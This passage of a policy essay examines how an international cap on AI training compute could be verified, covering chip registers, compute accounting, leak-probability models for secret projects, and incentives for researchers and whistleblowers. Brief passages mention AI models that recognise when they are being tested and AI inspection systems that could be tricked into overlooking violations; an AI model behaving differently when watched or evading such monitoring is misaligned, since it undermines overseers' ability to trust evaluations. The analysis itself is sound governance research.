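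OpenAI conceded that interpreting such standards would "inevitably require some degree of judgment", as quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. In 1960 the American government judged in secret whether its own small nuclear experiments counted as tests. AI companies that judged their own safeguards would also be tempted to judge in their own favor, which is presumably why both companies support independent evaluators. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that evaluators have received all the access they were promised, and writes that companies withheld some to protect their intellectual property. Inspectors enforcing a cap would need access to the same confidential information.

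The following table compares these measures with the draft agreement.

| Measure | What it restricts | How long the restriction lasts | Could a company still train a model with 5×10²⁶ FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July letter | Nothing yet | Not applicable | Yes |
| Anthropic's delay | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Yes, afterwards |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Use of a new model to build later ones | 14 days | Yes |
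| OpenAI's thresholds | Capability above an agreed level | Until the developer shows sufficient safeguards | Yes, with sufficient safeguards |
| Draft agreement | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Until the parties raise the cap | Only under an exemption |

Amodei rejects a pause and argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first. That is a reason for America not to stop alone, but Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If so, his opposition might disappear once China signed. An agreement with China would not change his mind if he opposes even a universal pause, whether because he expects AI to do too much good to give up or because he trusts his company to build it safely.

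### Surveys of researchers

Surveys reach people who do not sign letters, but the useful ones are several years old. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for joint pauses by AI developers, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent agreed that laboratories should pause development "if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected". The sample was small, and only some of the experts worked at AI companies. Respondents could also agree while expecting that the danger would never become great enough to justify a pause.

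In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran a much larger survey, of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change in speed affected all projects equally. About 35 per cent chose a slower rate, 27 per cent the current one and 38 per cent a faster one. Most researchers did not want a slowdown even if it would not put any project behind its rivals.

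These answers predate the incidents of 2026. The July letter suggests that opinion has since moved towards caution, but it shows only the views of those who signed it. In a new survey, researchers could ask staff at frontier AI companies directly whether they would accept a cap at 10²⁴ FLOP that also applied to China.

### Beijing and Chinese researchers

The Chinese reaction to Amodei's September essay was hostile. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party, as calling Amodei's plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Alberto also says that Xi Jinping called the plan a "Cold War playbook", but this is a passing remark in a newsletter and weak evidence of what Xi said.

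The newspaper's complaint had some basis. Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety while America keeps restricting exports to it, and he has said that the United States can pace development without losing its lead. A cap that stopped both countries at the same level would be a different offer, and might suit the country that was behind. At the Shenzhen summit in November, Xi called for cooperation on safety, which is compatible with such a cap but well short of agreeing to one.

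Some senior Chinese academics have supported certain limits on AI. In March 2024 the computer scientist Andrew Yao and several Chinese colleagues met Western researchers in Beijing and signed a statement that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Engineers at companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have said much less in public, and no letter from them comparable to *Pacing the Frontier* is known. This may not mean that they agree with their government, since opposing it would be riskier for them than opposing the US government is for Americans. The premise about staff therefore remains largely untested in China, one of the two countries whose participation matters most.

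### Money, rivalry and belief in the benefits

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and raised about $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. Its founders received nearly $2 billion, according to UNN. Many employees of AI companies also own shares, whose value depends on the expectation of more capable models. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay, so investors evidently did not mind it, although one day's trading is weak evidence. They would probably react very differently to a cap that ruled out the next model.

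Rivalry gives staff a reason to oppose their company slowing down alone. 80,000 Hours explains that if OpenAI pauses for a month, its competitors gain about a month. Once AI systems can do all the work of AI research, a month's pause might gain those competitors several months. OpenAI wrote into its rules in 2025 that it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protection. In November, The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* noted that leading companies had kept releasing advanced models while calling for a slowdown.

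A cap that bound every company would remove this reason, but only if staff trusted the inspections. Soviet biologists had no way to check the KGB's claim that the Americans were cheating, and AI researchers could hear the same claim about China.

Belief in the benefits of AI would be harder to overcome, because it does not depend on what rivals do. In his September essay, Amodei predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He adds that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an early statement of its aims, that the possible benefits were so great that stopping development forever was neither possible nor desirable. Someone who believes this will expect every year under a cap to bring deaths that AI could have prevented, however well inspectors enforce the cap.

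Supporters of a slowdown reply that people could keep using existing models. 80,000 Hours argues that today's systems could transform medicine and science without larger training runs, and the draft agreement allows exemptions for medicine. This may satisfy researchers who mainly want AI put to good use, but it will not satisfy those who think the cures depend on systems that nobody has trained yet.

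## Whether a forbidden AI project could be kept secret

Some researchers would probably want to continue frontier work after a ban, and a government might help them do it in secret. Outsiders could discover such a project through its chips, its experiments or the people who know about it. A large training run would be hard to hide because it needs so much equipment. Experiments on a few chips give outsiders almost nothing to detect, so finding them depends mostly on someone revealing them.

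### Finding the chips

*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), by scientific advisers to the United Nations, describes computing power as one of the most promising things to check, because frontier AI depends on it. Inspectors could search for secret data centres or track the chips. Scher and Thiergart recommend both in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), but they expect tracking chips to work better because so few companies can make them. Inspectors could also count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to make sure nobody removes them. Newer chips could report their location, which would make some inspections unnecessary, but engineers would first have to protect the chips against tampering.

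A register would not include chips that disappeared before counting began. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents to China by the end of 2025. (One H100 equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip.) Its median estimate is 660,000, or about 3 per cent of the world's stock. The Chinese authorities may know where many of these chips are, but American inspectors would depend on China to declare them.

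*Introducing Plan A* (2026), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarises a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, for joint American and Chinese control of AI. The group estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Most are in enormous data centres, and sellers' customer records would reveal many of the rest. A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by the same group, quotes a related estimate. If China began diverting chips a year before the agreement, it could probably keep 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States clear proof of a violation. The group says that its members had different intuitions about secret projects and that it is very uncertain.

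A register could account for nearly every chip in the world and still miss enough for a serious violation. If 660,000 chips are 3 per cent of the stock, the total at the end of 2025 was about 22 million. Between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of that is 22,000 to 310,000 chips. At half their peak speed, 22,000 H100s would need about 18 months for a frontier run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP, and 310,000 would need five to six weeks.

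The AI Futures Project calculates that a project using the untraced 1.5 per cent would need more than ten years to give its country a decisive advantage. But that estimate is for AI that can rapidly improve itself, which is much harder to build than another copy of today's frontier models. Plan A also lets lawful projects keep advancing under inspection. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, report the argument that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with lawful ones. Under a strict cap, lawful projects would stop advancing, so even a slow secret project could eventually overtake them.

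Hidden chips also need electricity. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, and the rest of the server and the cooling roughly double that. The 130,000 chips needed to finish a frontier training run in three months would therefore draw about 180 megawatts, as much as 150,000 American homes use. Satellites can photograph the power lines and cooling equipment for a site of that size. The roughly 260 chips needed for a run at the cap would use no more power than a large supermarket.

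Spreading a large run over many hidden sites would make each site less conspicuous. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has since tightened the definition of a cluster in its draft agreement to make this harder. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), the change nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier run on unregistered hardware. The violator would also need technicians to visit tens of thousands of installations, and any technician might report the operation. An inspection of one installation might lead to the others. MIRI thinks such an operation is highly unlikely to stay secret, though it had published only a summary of the research behind this claim.

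### Checking what registered chips do

Most AI chips would stay in use under a cap, because people could still run existing models, so inspectors would have to make sure nobody was using registered chips for forbidden training. One approach is compute accounting, in which the operator of a data centre lists everything its chips have done and inspectors check the list. Both sides then work out whether the unaccounted-for chip time would be enough for a violation.

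A registered site with 10,000 H100s can supply 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. A frontier run needs about 280 million, 13 times as many, so the site could not hide one by falsifying its records. But a run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs only 560,000 chip-hours, or 2.6 per cent of the site's total. To rule out such a run, inspectors would have to account for more than 97 per cent of the site's work, or more than 99.7 per cent at a site with 100,000 chips.

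*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not yet been peer reviewed, proposes six layers of verification.

| Layer | What it would contribute | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Records of what each chip has run | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers whom the other side may not trust |
| Taps on the connections between chips | A comparison of the data traffic with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
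| External sensors, such as power meters | Evidence of how hard the chips worked, backed by repeating some of the declared work | The repeat runs need computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Success depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Contradictions between different people's accounts | Some people can lie without detection |
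| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted signals and hacking | Third parties cannot easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues think each layer, once complete, could verify compliance on its own. A violator would then have to defeat all six. But violators could probably get around the first three until engineers make substantial progress. The other three need no new technology, and governments could start using them soon, although nobody knows how well they would work.

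The paper also has a narrower aim than enforcing the draft agreement. Baker and colleagues want to oversee projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and they deliberately leave smaller activities alone. Their methods suit a limit on frontier runs, but a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would require inspectors to notice projects a tenth the size of those or smaller.

Some simpler checks might work sooner. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the connections between groups of chips. Answering users' questions requires little data exchange between groups, but training a large model across many groups requires far more. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to a company's code. Power readings alone are less useful, because a determined violator could try to disguise forbidden work as permitted work.

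Cost is unlikely to prevent any of this. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the monitoring hardware would initially cost less than $10 billion and might add between 0.1 and 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the technology could be ready in one to two years, but Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that most of the methods they had studied needed years of development. Inspectors could still begin counting chips immediately.

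### How better algorithms weaken a fixed cap

If algorithms kept improving, inspectors would have to look for smaller projects every year. The drafters and RAND, an American policy research organisation, both estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, the computation needed to reach a given capability halves about every seven and a half months.

The following table applies this formula to a run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP. The last column is based on the drafters' view of which sites intelligence services could find.

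| Years from now | FLOP needed to match today's frontier | H100s needed to finish in 90 days | Could intelligence services find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5×10²⁶ | 130,000 | Easily |
| 2 | 5.6×10²⁵ | 14,000 | Probably |
| 4 | 6.2×10²⁴ | 1,600 | Unclear |
| 6 | 6.9×10²³ | 180 | Doubtful |

If the parties divided the cap by three every year to keep it equally strict, it would reach 10²² FLOP after a little more than four years. Sixteen H100s can do that much computation in about two weeks, so inspectors would have to watch university departments and small firms as well as big data centres.

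The AI Futures Project thinks this progress limits how long governments can verify an agreement. Its *Introducing Plan A* argues that once ordinary academic computers can train a dangerous system, two governments that distrust each other can no longer check what the other is doing. The group thinks governments could delay that point for a while with few drawbacks, but that preventing it altogether might require authoritarian measures or slower economic growth. It therefore wants governments to use the agreement to make AI safe within a decade or two.

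However, the threefold rate might not continue under a cap. Companies achieved it while they were training ever larger models and hiring more researchers. The benefit of some of the most important improvements also depends on the size of the training run. Researchers who could not train large models would find it harder to discover such improvements or confirm that they worked.

### Research on a handful of chips

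The draft bans restricted research to slow this progress. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), by the draft's lead author, examines how governments could check compliance with such a ban. Scher cites an analysis by his colleague Peter Barnett of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with less than 8 H100 equivalents, or around 10²¹ FLOP in total. Eight H100s can do that much computation in three days, and the draft's approval requirement starts at ten times that amount. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every eight-H100 cluster in the world.

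Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team with a promising result on eight chips would eventually want a larger test. It could use hidden chips or try to disguise the test as permitted training on a registered cluster. Scher therefore wants inspectors to check the code of training runs on registered clusters for unfamiliar methods. This would keep a secret discovery off most of the world's large computers, but the team could still use it on chips that inspectors had not found.

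Inspectors could also look for the results of forbidden research. If a company released a model that was much better than its computing budget could explain, somebody had probably found a better algorithm or better data. Scher warns that such a model would justify an investigation but not prove a violation, because researchers cannot yet predict capabilities well from the inputs to training. Some recent models also recognise when they are being tested, which makes test results less reliable. Inspectors could not test a model at all if a secret project never released it.

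Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms. Eight would help find secret projects, twelve would supervise known organisations, five would check what registered chips are doing, and three would stop dangerous models, algorithms and data from spreading. He acknowledges that five of the 28 are not verification in the usual sense, including having world leaders declare publicly that taking part in a secret project is a serious offence, even for someone following orders.

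Known companies would be fairly easy to supervise. Inspectors could work there full time, as they have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Software could record what researchers do on their work computers, and employees from different departments could sign statements that no forbidden research was under way. Scher admits that these statements would not stop a highly competent violator. Closer surveillance would be more effective, but he warns that governments could use it for political repression or to suppress lawful research.

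Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence services are the most likely to expose secret projects. Intelligence services could watch for people renting AI chips, companies hiring unusual specialists, or leading researchers who suddenly stop publishing. They could also pose as recruiters to catch researchers willing to join an illegal project. Researchers have to write down what they have tried, so international inspectors with search warrants might find notes and records, as inspectors did in Iraq.

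Two of the legal precedents, both from the Chemical Weapons Convention, offer only limited encouragement. Members may demand an inspection of any facility at short notice, and the host may not refuse, but no member has ever used this right. Inspectors may also interview staff. Scher suggests that a researcher's own government could oversee interviews to prevent misconduct by the inspectors, but this could silence witnesses, as Iraq's minders did.

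Scher also expects a ban to discourage most researchers before any inspector arrives, because frontier research would become a crime, investors would withdraw, and many people would be ashamed to continue. He informally estimates that total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative and says it depends on credible enforcement. Out of 20,000 researchers, that would be equivalent to 200 to 2,000 people working full time.

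The effect on a cap depends on how much algorithmic progress would slow as a result. If progress slowed in proportion to effort, cutting effort to 10 per cent of today's level would reduce the threefold yearly gain to about 12 per cent. It would then be 57 years, instead of a little under six, before today's frontier run could fit under the cap. This is probably too hopeful, because ten times as many researchers rarely make discoveries ten times as fast. If progress followed the square root of effort, the run would fit in about 18 years, or in 57 years if effort fell to 1 per cent. Nobody has measured which rule is more accurate, and a single discovery as important as the transformer would bring any of these dates forward.

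### The chance that somebody talks

A simple model shows how the size of a secret project affects its chance of exposure. Suppose that N people know the secret and that each has the same small chance, p, of revealing it in any year. Over t years, the expected number of leaks is pNt. If people leak independently of one another, the chance that nobody does is exp(−pNt). The chance of at least one leak is therefore

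P = 1 − exp(−pNt).

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used a similar model to show that conspiracies such as a faked moon landing would require an implausible number of people to keep quiet. In place of pN, he used 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, the chance that at least one person talks within a year. The two are almost equal when pN is small. But his term can never exceed 1, so his formula, unlike the simpler one, never gives more than an 86 per cent chance of exposure over two years, however many people know.

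Grimes estimated p from three secrets that insiders had exposed, assuming that each had reached at least an even chance of exposure by the time it came out.

- Edward Snowden exposed the PRISM internet surveillance programme of America's National Security Agency (NSA) after about six years. With 30,000 staff, this gives p = 4.09×10⁻⁶, or about four chances in a million per person per year.
- In the Tuskegee study, American health officials left men with syphilis untreated for 25 years after penicillin had become available. With 6,700 staff, p is 4.20×10⁻⁶.
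- The FBI's forensic laboratory hid unreliable methods for six years. With 500 staff, p is 2.45×10⁻⁴, about 60 times higher.

Grimes used the lowest figure to give conspirators the benefit of the doubt. That figure is based on everyone at the NSA, although far fewer people knew about the programme, so it makes each person look more discreet than they were.

The Soviet biological weapons programme gives a similar result. Two senior staff defected in about 20 years. If Biopreparat had 40,000 employees, p was 2 ÷ (40,000 × 20), or 2.5×10⁻⁶. If only one in ten knew the work was for weapons, p was 2.5×10⁻⁵. With only two defections, the true rate could easily have been several times higher or lower.

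The next table gives the chance of at least one leak within two years for secret projects of different sizes.

| Yearly chance that one person talks (p) | 100 people | 1,000 people | 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.09×10⁻⁶ (Grimes's low estimate) | 0.1% | 0.8% | 8% |
| 2.5×10⁻⁵ (Soviet programme, if one in ten knew) | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 2.45×10⁻⁴ (FBI laboratory) | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1.15×10⁻³ | 21% | 90% | Almost certain |

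At Grimes's low estimate, a secret AI project of 1,000 people would have less than a 1 per cent chance of a leak in two years. For a 90 per cent chance, roughly one person in 870 would have to talk each year (p ≈ 1.15×10⁻³). That rate is about 280 times Grimes's low estimate but less than five times the FBI figure, so it is not an absurd target for an agreement that protects and rewards informants.

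Small teams are much less likely to leak. About 14 South Korean scientists enriched uranium with lasers. Even if p, each person's yearly chance of leaking, had been 1.15×10⁻³ for them, the model gives only a 6 per cent chance that at least one would have talked within four years.

These percentages are rough, with errors in both directions. Grimes could use only secrets that came out, so his cases may make people look more talkative than they are. He thinks his cautious staff numbers more than make up for this. The number of people who know a secret can also change, and *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* accounts for this in a later version of the model. For an AI project, N should include people who have left and those who turned down an invitation to join. A project that had to approach 3,000 researchers to recruit 1,000 would have many more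 possible informants than employees.

The value of p also varies with circumstances. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* discusses the philosopher Charles Pigden's idea of "defectibility", that people are more likely to expose a secret when they have little to lose and much to gain. A Soviet biologist risked execution and could rarely travel. An AI researcher in California who reported an illegal laboratory would face far less danger, so the Soviet value of p is probably much too low for the United States. It may be more accurate for a secret project run by an authoritarian government.

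People do not decide independently whether to leak, either. One defection can encourage others, and a political crisis can prompt many people to talk at once. Colleagues can also keep each other quiet, especially if they all believe that a rival country is cheating. The model spreads the risk evenly over the years, but a real project might stay secret for a decade and then be exposed within a month.

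The greatest weakness of relying on informants is that a leak can stop a forbidden AI project only if someone with the power to act believes the report and wants to use it. The FBI chemist Frederic Whitehurst sent his superiors several hundred letters about the laboratory's faults between 1992 and 1997, and they ignored them. Officials in the Tuskegee case heard ethical objections years before the press did. Germany's secret work in Russia became public in the 1920s, but the Allies withdrew their inspectors anyway.

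The model also leaves out discovery by outsiders, which would make exposure more likely. If the staff of a secret project had a 39 per cent chance of exposing it and chip records had a separate 40 per cent chance, the combined chance of exposure would be 63 per cent. This assumes that the two methods fail independently, but a government able to keep chips off the register might also be good at keeping its scientists quiet.

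The risk of detection can deter a violator even when detection is uncertain. According to *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. A 10 per cent risk might deter a company if getting caught would destroy its business and send its managers to prison. A government that expected AI to decide the balance of power might accept a 60 per cent risk, particularly if it doubted that other countries would impose serious penalties.

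### When AI systems do the research

Automation could make a secret project much smaller. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. A project that now needs 1,000 people might then need only 50. If p, each person's chance of talking in a given year, were 1.15×10⁻³, the chance of a leak within two years would fall from 90 to 11 per cent. It would return to 90 per cent only if p rose to 2.3 per cent. If the AI systems also worked faster than people, the project would need to stay secret for less time.

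Copies of an AI system are also harder to find than scientists, who may travel to conferences or complain about work to their families. This is especially true if the system is small enough to run on consumer hardware. The project would still need chips to run the copies, but far fewer than for a large training run. For this reason, Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult problem of all. Today a secret project needs both skilled people and computing power, and investigators can look for either. Once AI systems can do the research unaided, investigators will be able to look only for the chips.

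An agreement signed before then could try to keep such systems from spreading. Scher suggests limiting computer code to 5 per cent of a model's training data and rejecting models that score too highly on tests of AI research. Companies could also guard the parameters of their most capable models more closely, although he doubts the companies' security would stop a well-resourced government from stealing them. If capable models were already available to download when the agreement began, these measures would come too late.

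The same technology could help inspectors. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors use AI systems to search a company's records for possible violations. These systems could check far more code and correspondence than people could. Scher adds that such a system might report only whether it had found forbidden research, so the company could keep its other secrets. Both sides would need to be sure that nobody had tricked the system or trained it to overlook violations.

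Inspectors could go further on registered chips and monitor everything an AI system doing research reads and writes. Few people would accept such surveillance of human scientists, but monitoring a machine raises fewer objections. Developers could also train AI systems to refuse work that breaks an agreement. Scher and Thiergart thought this would probably be feasible for the systems of 2024 after a few years' effort, but perhaps extremely difficult for more capable ones. Neither measure would affect a secret data centre whose owners had removed the safeguards.

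AI may also change how intelligence services find such places. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, predicts that AI will make technical surveillance cheap but spread so much disinformation that human sources become more important. It also warns that security services could use AI to predict where foreign intelligence officers will meet their informants. A secret project with 50 staff would give foreign officers few people to recruit, and its government could watch all 50.

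## What would make AI researchers comply, leave or report

A secret AI project has to recruit people and then keep them quiet. Its chances depend on what each of them stands to gain or lose, and governments can change that with prison terms, salaries, visas and rewards.

### One researcher's choice

Suppose someone offers a researcher forbidden work. If nobody discovers it, the work is worth G to the researcher, counting the salary, the interest of the problem and any belief that the result will do good. With probability d, the researcher gets caught, gains nothing and suffers a loss, L. Lawful work is worth S. Refusing the offer costs R, which is zero if whoever makes it has no power over the researcher. Joining then pays when

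(1 − d)G − dL > S − R,

or, rearranged, when d < (G − S + R) ÷ (G + L).

Only the relative sizes of these numbers matter. Suppose a private team makes a researcher an offer where G is 10, L is 20, S is 1 and R is 0. The researcher does better by joining if the chance of getting caught is below 9 ÷ 30, or 0.30. If S, the value of lawful work, rises from 1 to 4, the threshold falls to 0.20, and a researcher who expects a 25 per cent chance of getting caught would refuse instead of joining.

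A government that orders its own researchers to break the cap changes two of the numbers. It will not prosecute people for obeying, so L is 0, and it can ruin the career of anyone who refuses, so R might be 5. The left side of the first formula becomes 10(1 − d), which is never negative, and the right side becomes −4, so researchers do better by joining whatever the value of d.

| Situation | G | L | S | R | Joining pays when d is |
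|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private team | 10 | 20 | 1 | 0 | below 0.30 |
| Private team, better lawful work | 10 | 20 | 4 | 0 | below 0.20 |
| Private team, double the penalty | 10 | 40 | 1 | 0 | below 0.18 |
| Private team, both changes | 10 | 40 | 4 | 0 | below 0.12 |
| Government order | 10 | 0 | 1 | 5 | anything |
| Government order, better lawful work | 10 | 0 | 4 | 5 | anything |
| Government order, but a foreign court can punish | 10 | 20 | 1 | 5 | below 0.47 |

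Penalties and salaries are effective against rogue teams because the state backs both. When the state runs the project itself, it also decides whom to prosecute and who may take another job. Lawful work would have to be worth more than 15 to tempt away a researcher who was sure the project would stay secret, and the researcher would still need permission to leave.

But coercion also creates a risk for the government. A researcher who thinks the project is dangerous might put G at −3 and would turn down a private team. Under a government order, the same person joins, because −3 is better than −4. Jafar Dhia Jafar agreed to lead Iraq's enrichment work after about 20 months in detention. A government that recruits this way ends up with staff who would prefer the project to fail, and some of them may tell outsiders about it.

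Staff would again have something to fear if they expected a foreign court or a later government to punish them even for following orders. Scher and colleagues suggest in a footnote that states could treat a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. But neither the United States nor China belongs to the International Criminal Court, so researchers in either country would have little reason to expect a trial while their government stayed in power.

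People rarely make this calculation, and they can only guess at d. The formula is most useful for showing which policies would change someone's choice.

### Penalties at home and abroad

Under the draft agreement, every member country needs an agency that stays in touch with researchers, explains what the rules forbid, and imposes penalties severe enough to deter violations. Scher and colleagues cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which provided for fines and imprisonment for disclosing nuclear secrets. The agency would also offer a secure way to hand over forbidden results found by accident. Otherwise, a scientist who discovered a much better training method while doing lawful work would have a reason to hide it.

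Severe penalties cannot make up for poor detection. If a researcher in the first example thought the chance of getting caught was 5 per cent, they would join unless the penalty was at least 170, or 17 times the gain. A 5 per cent chance may be realistic for a small team working on a few chips.

Harsh penalties can also silence people who have already joined an illegal training run. An engineer who has second thoughts after a year on the project would be confessing to a crime by reporting it. Competition authorities solve this problem by granting immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel who confesses. The draft agreement forbids retaliatory criminal action against whistleblowers, but it does not specify whether they can be prosecuted for their own part in a violation. An explicit amnesty for the first person to come forward would be easy to provide, and it would give everyone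 in a secret team a reason to worry that someone else will report first.

The draft's duties also cover work done across borders. Members must not assist forbidden research by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. The drafters have in mind cases such as a company in one country that hires an employee in a second to operate chips in a third. Each of the three governments would be responsible for stopping its part of the work.

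In an essay on countries outside the agreement, the MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that researchers who do dangerous work should still face the risk of arrest after moving to such a country. It also wants governments to discourage people with sensitive knowledge from travelling to these countries, as the United States already does for staff at some research institutions. A country that had recruited foreign AI researchers would be unlikely to hand them over, but the researchers could no longer safely visit their families or change planes in a member state. That is a serious loss for people used to an international career.

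### Researchers who move to countries outside the cap

Even a few emigrants could matter. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at around 5,000. They also cite a 2025 interview in which David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, estimated that he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a huge computing budget. A country that attracted twenty of them would have a substantial share of the world's experience in running such projects.

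Researchers who moved to a country outside an AI agreement would still need chips. The German engineers who worked abroad in the 1920s went to countries that had steel, shipyards and airfields, whereas a country outside the agreement would have trouble buying or making advanced chips. The MIRI team adds that the country's existing chips would wear out. The team accepts that research in such countries could eventually cancel the members' advantage in computing power, but expects this to take many years. That delay is less reassuring for a cap that is supposed to last for decades.

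Immigration law could make the problem worse. About two-thirds of the top AI researchers in the United States studied elsewhere, mostly in China and India, according to figures cited in *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal for a pledge by AI staff. Some now have permanent residence or citizenship, but those on H-1B work visas have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lose their jobs. A cap that closed frontier projects could therefore force skilled people to leave the United States, the country that most wants to keep them. Congress could prevent this by extending their visas. In 1992 it similarly offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet scientists with expertise in weapons and other advanced technology.

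The Soviet collapse is the best available test of how many weapons scientists leave for hostile countries when their work disappears, and few left. Schweitzer's *Swords into Market Shares* (2000) found that few Russian weapons specialists had sold their secrets, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories to work as traders and handymen. Many AI researchers would have far better alternatives, so most would probably also stay within the law.

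But knowledge can spread without anyone emigrating. Parrish and Robinson (2000) explain that by 2000 the concern had shifted to institutes in the former Soviet Union that trained foreign specialists at home. In July 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg, citing national security. A study published by the National Academies Press warns that one or two people like Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who gave American bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, could do great damage. An AI researcher could teach a foreign team by video call, which would be much harder to notice than a move abroad.

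### Paying scientists to do other work

After the Soviet collapse, Western governments paid weapons scientists to do peaceful research. Much of the money went through the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, created by a 1992 agreement. By 2010 the centre had spent over $850 million on more than 2,700 projects, according to WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates*. That August, President Dmitri Medvedev announced that Russia would leave the centre.

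*Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) examined whether such payments made scientists less willing to work for hostile governments. Deborah Yarsike Ball, an analyst at the Livermore weapons laboratory, and Theodore Gerber, a sociologist at the University of Wisconsin, surveyed 602 physicists, biologists and chemists at twenty Russian institutes. Half had received Western grants, 12 per cent had applied without success, and 38 per cent had never applied.

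About one in five Russian scientists surveyed said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a lecture that Ball gave in December 2004, puts the share at 12 per cent among those with Western grants and 25 per cent among those without. With about 300 people in each group, this gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Older scientists, women and people living near Moscow were less willing to go, while experience of weapons research made no difference.

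But the Western grants may not have caused the whole gap. They were not awarded at random, and scientists with good Western contacts may have found it easier to win one and been less interested in North Korea to begin with. Grants from Russian sources did not reduce willingness to work in these countries, according to a conference paper on the survey, also called *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*. That weakens the objection, because if successful scientists were simply more reluctant to go, those with Russian grants should have been less willing too. However, the Russian grants may have been too small to matter, or may not have brought the foreign contacts that came with Western money.

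The survey had other limits. A programme that supported the Moscow centre funded the survey to assess the centre's work. Russia's nuclear ministry refused access to its institutes, so the survey missed the scientists with the most dangerous knowledge. The question was also hypothetical, and far fewer than a fifth of Russian weapons scientists are known to have gone.

Another study, *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2017), has a stronger design but measures something else. It examined a programme, funded by the financier George Soros soon after the Soviet Union broke up, that gave grants to more than 28,000 scientists. A formula decided who was eligible, so Ganguli could compare scientists just above the cut-off with those just below it, who should have been almost identical except for the money. For scientists near the cut-off, a grant more than doubled their publications and made them significantly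 more likely to stay in science, and these effects lasted.

This is good evidence that grants can keep scientists in research. It does not show that grants keep anyone from building weapons, and a scientist can stay in science by emigrating. Ganguli also stresses that the grants came when other funding was very low. According to Ball, the Russian state cut its spending on science by 75 per cent between 1991 and 1994, so a modest grant could determine whether someone stayed in science or sold goods in a market.

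AI researchers are in a very different position. Some are already rich, and many could earn well elsewhere in the software industry. Paying each of the 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies $1 million a year would cost $5 billion, close to what the United States planned to spend each year on Stockpile Stewardship. Governments could afford that, but for people who already have plenty of money, S depends more on whether the permitted work is interesting.

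AI researchers would still have plenty to do under the draft agreement, which encourages AI research in medicine, materials science, climate modelling and robotics, provided the work does not advance general capabilities. The MIRI team also wants funded posts in safer research for former AI developers, partly because competing offers would make those developers more expensive for rogue states to hire. Such posts would suit researchers who like hard technical problems, but would hold little appeal for someone who wants to build the most capable system in the world.

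### Protecting and rewarding people who report

Existing whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking. AI employees complained about this in an open letter in June 2024, because the risks that worried them usually didn't involve breaking the law. Governments have since begun to extend protection to people who report such risks.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain colleagues. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The definition of protected staff excludes many engineers who train models, but California's general labour law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the government.

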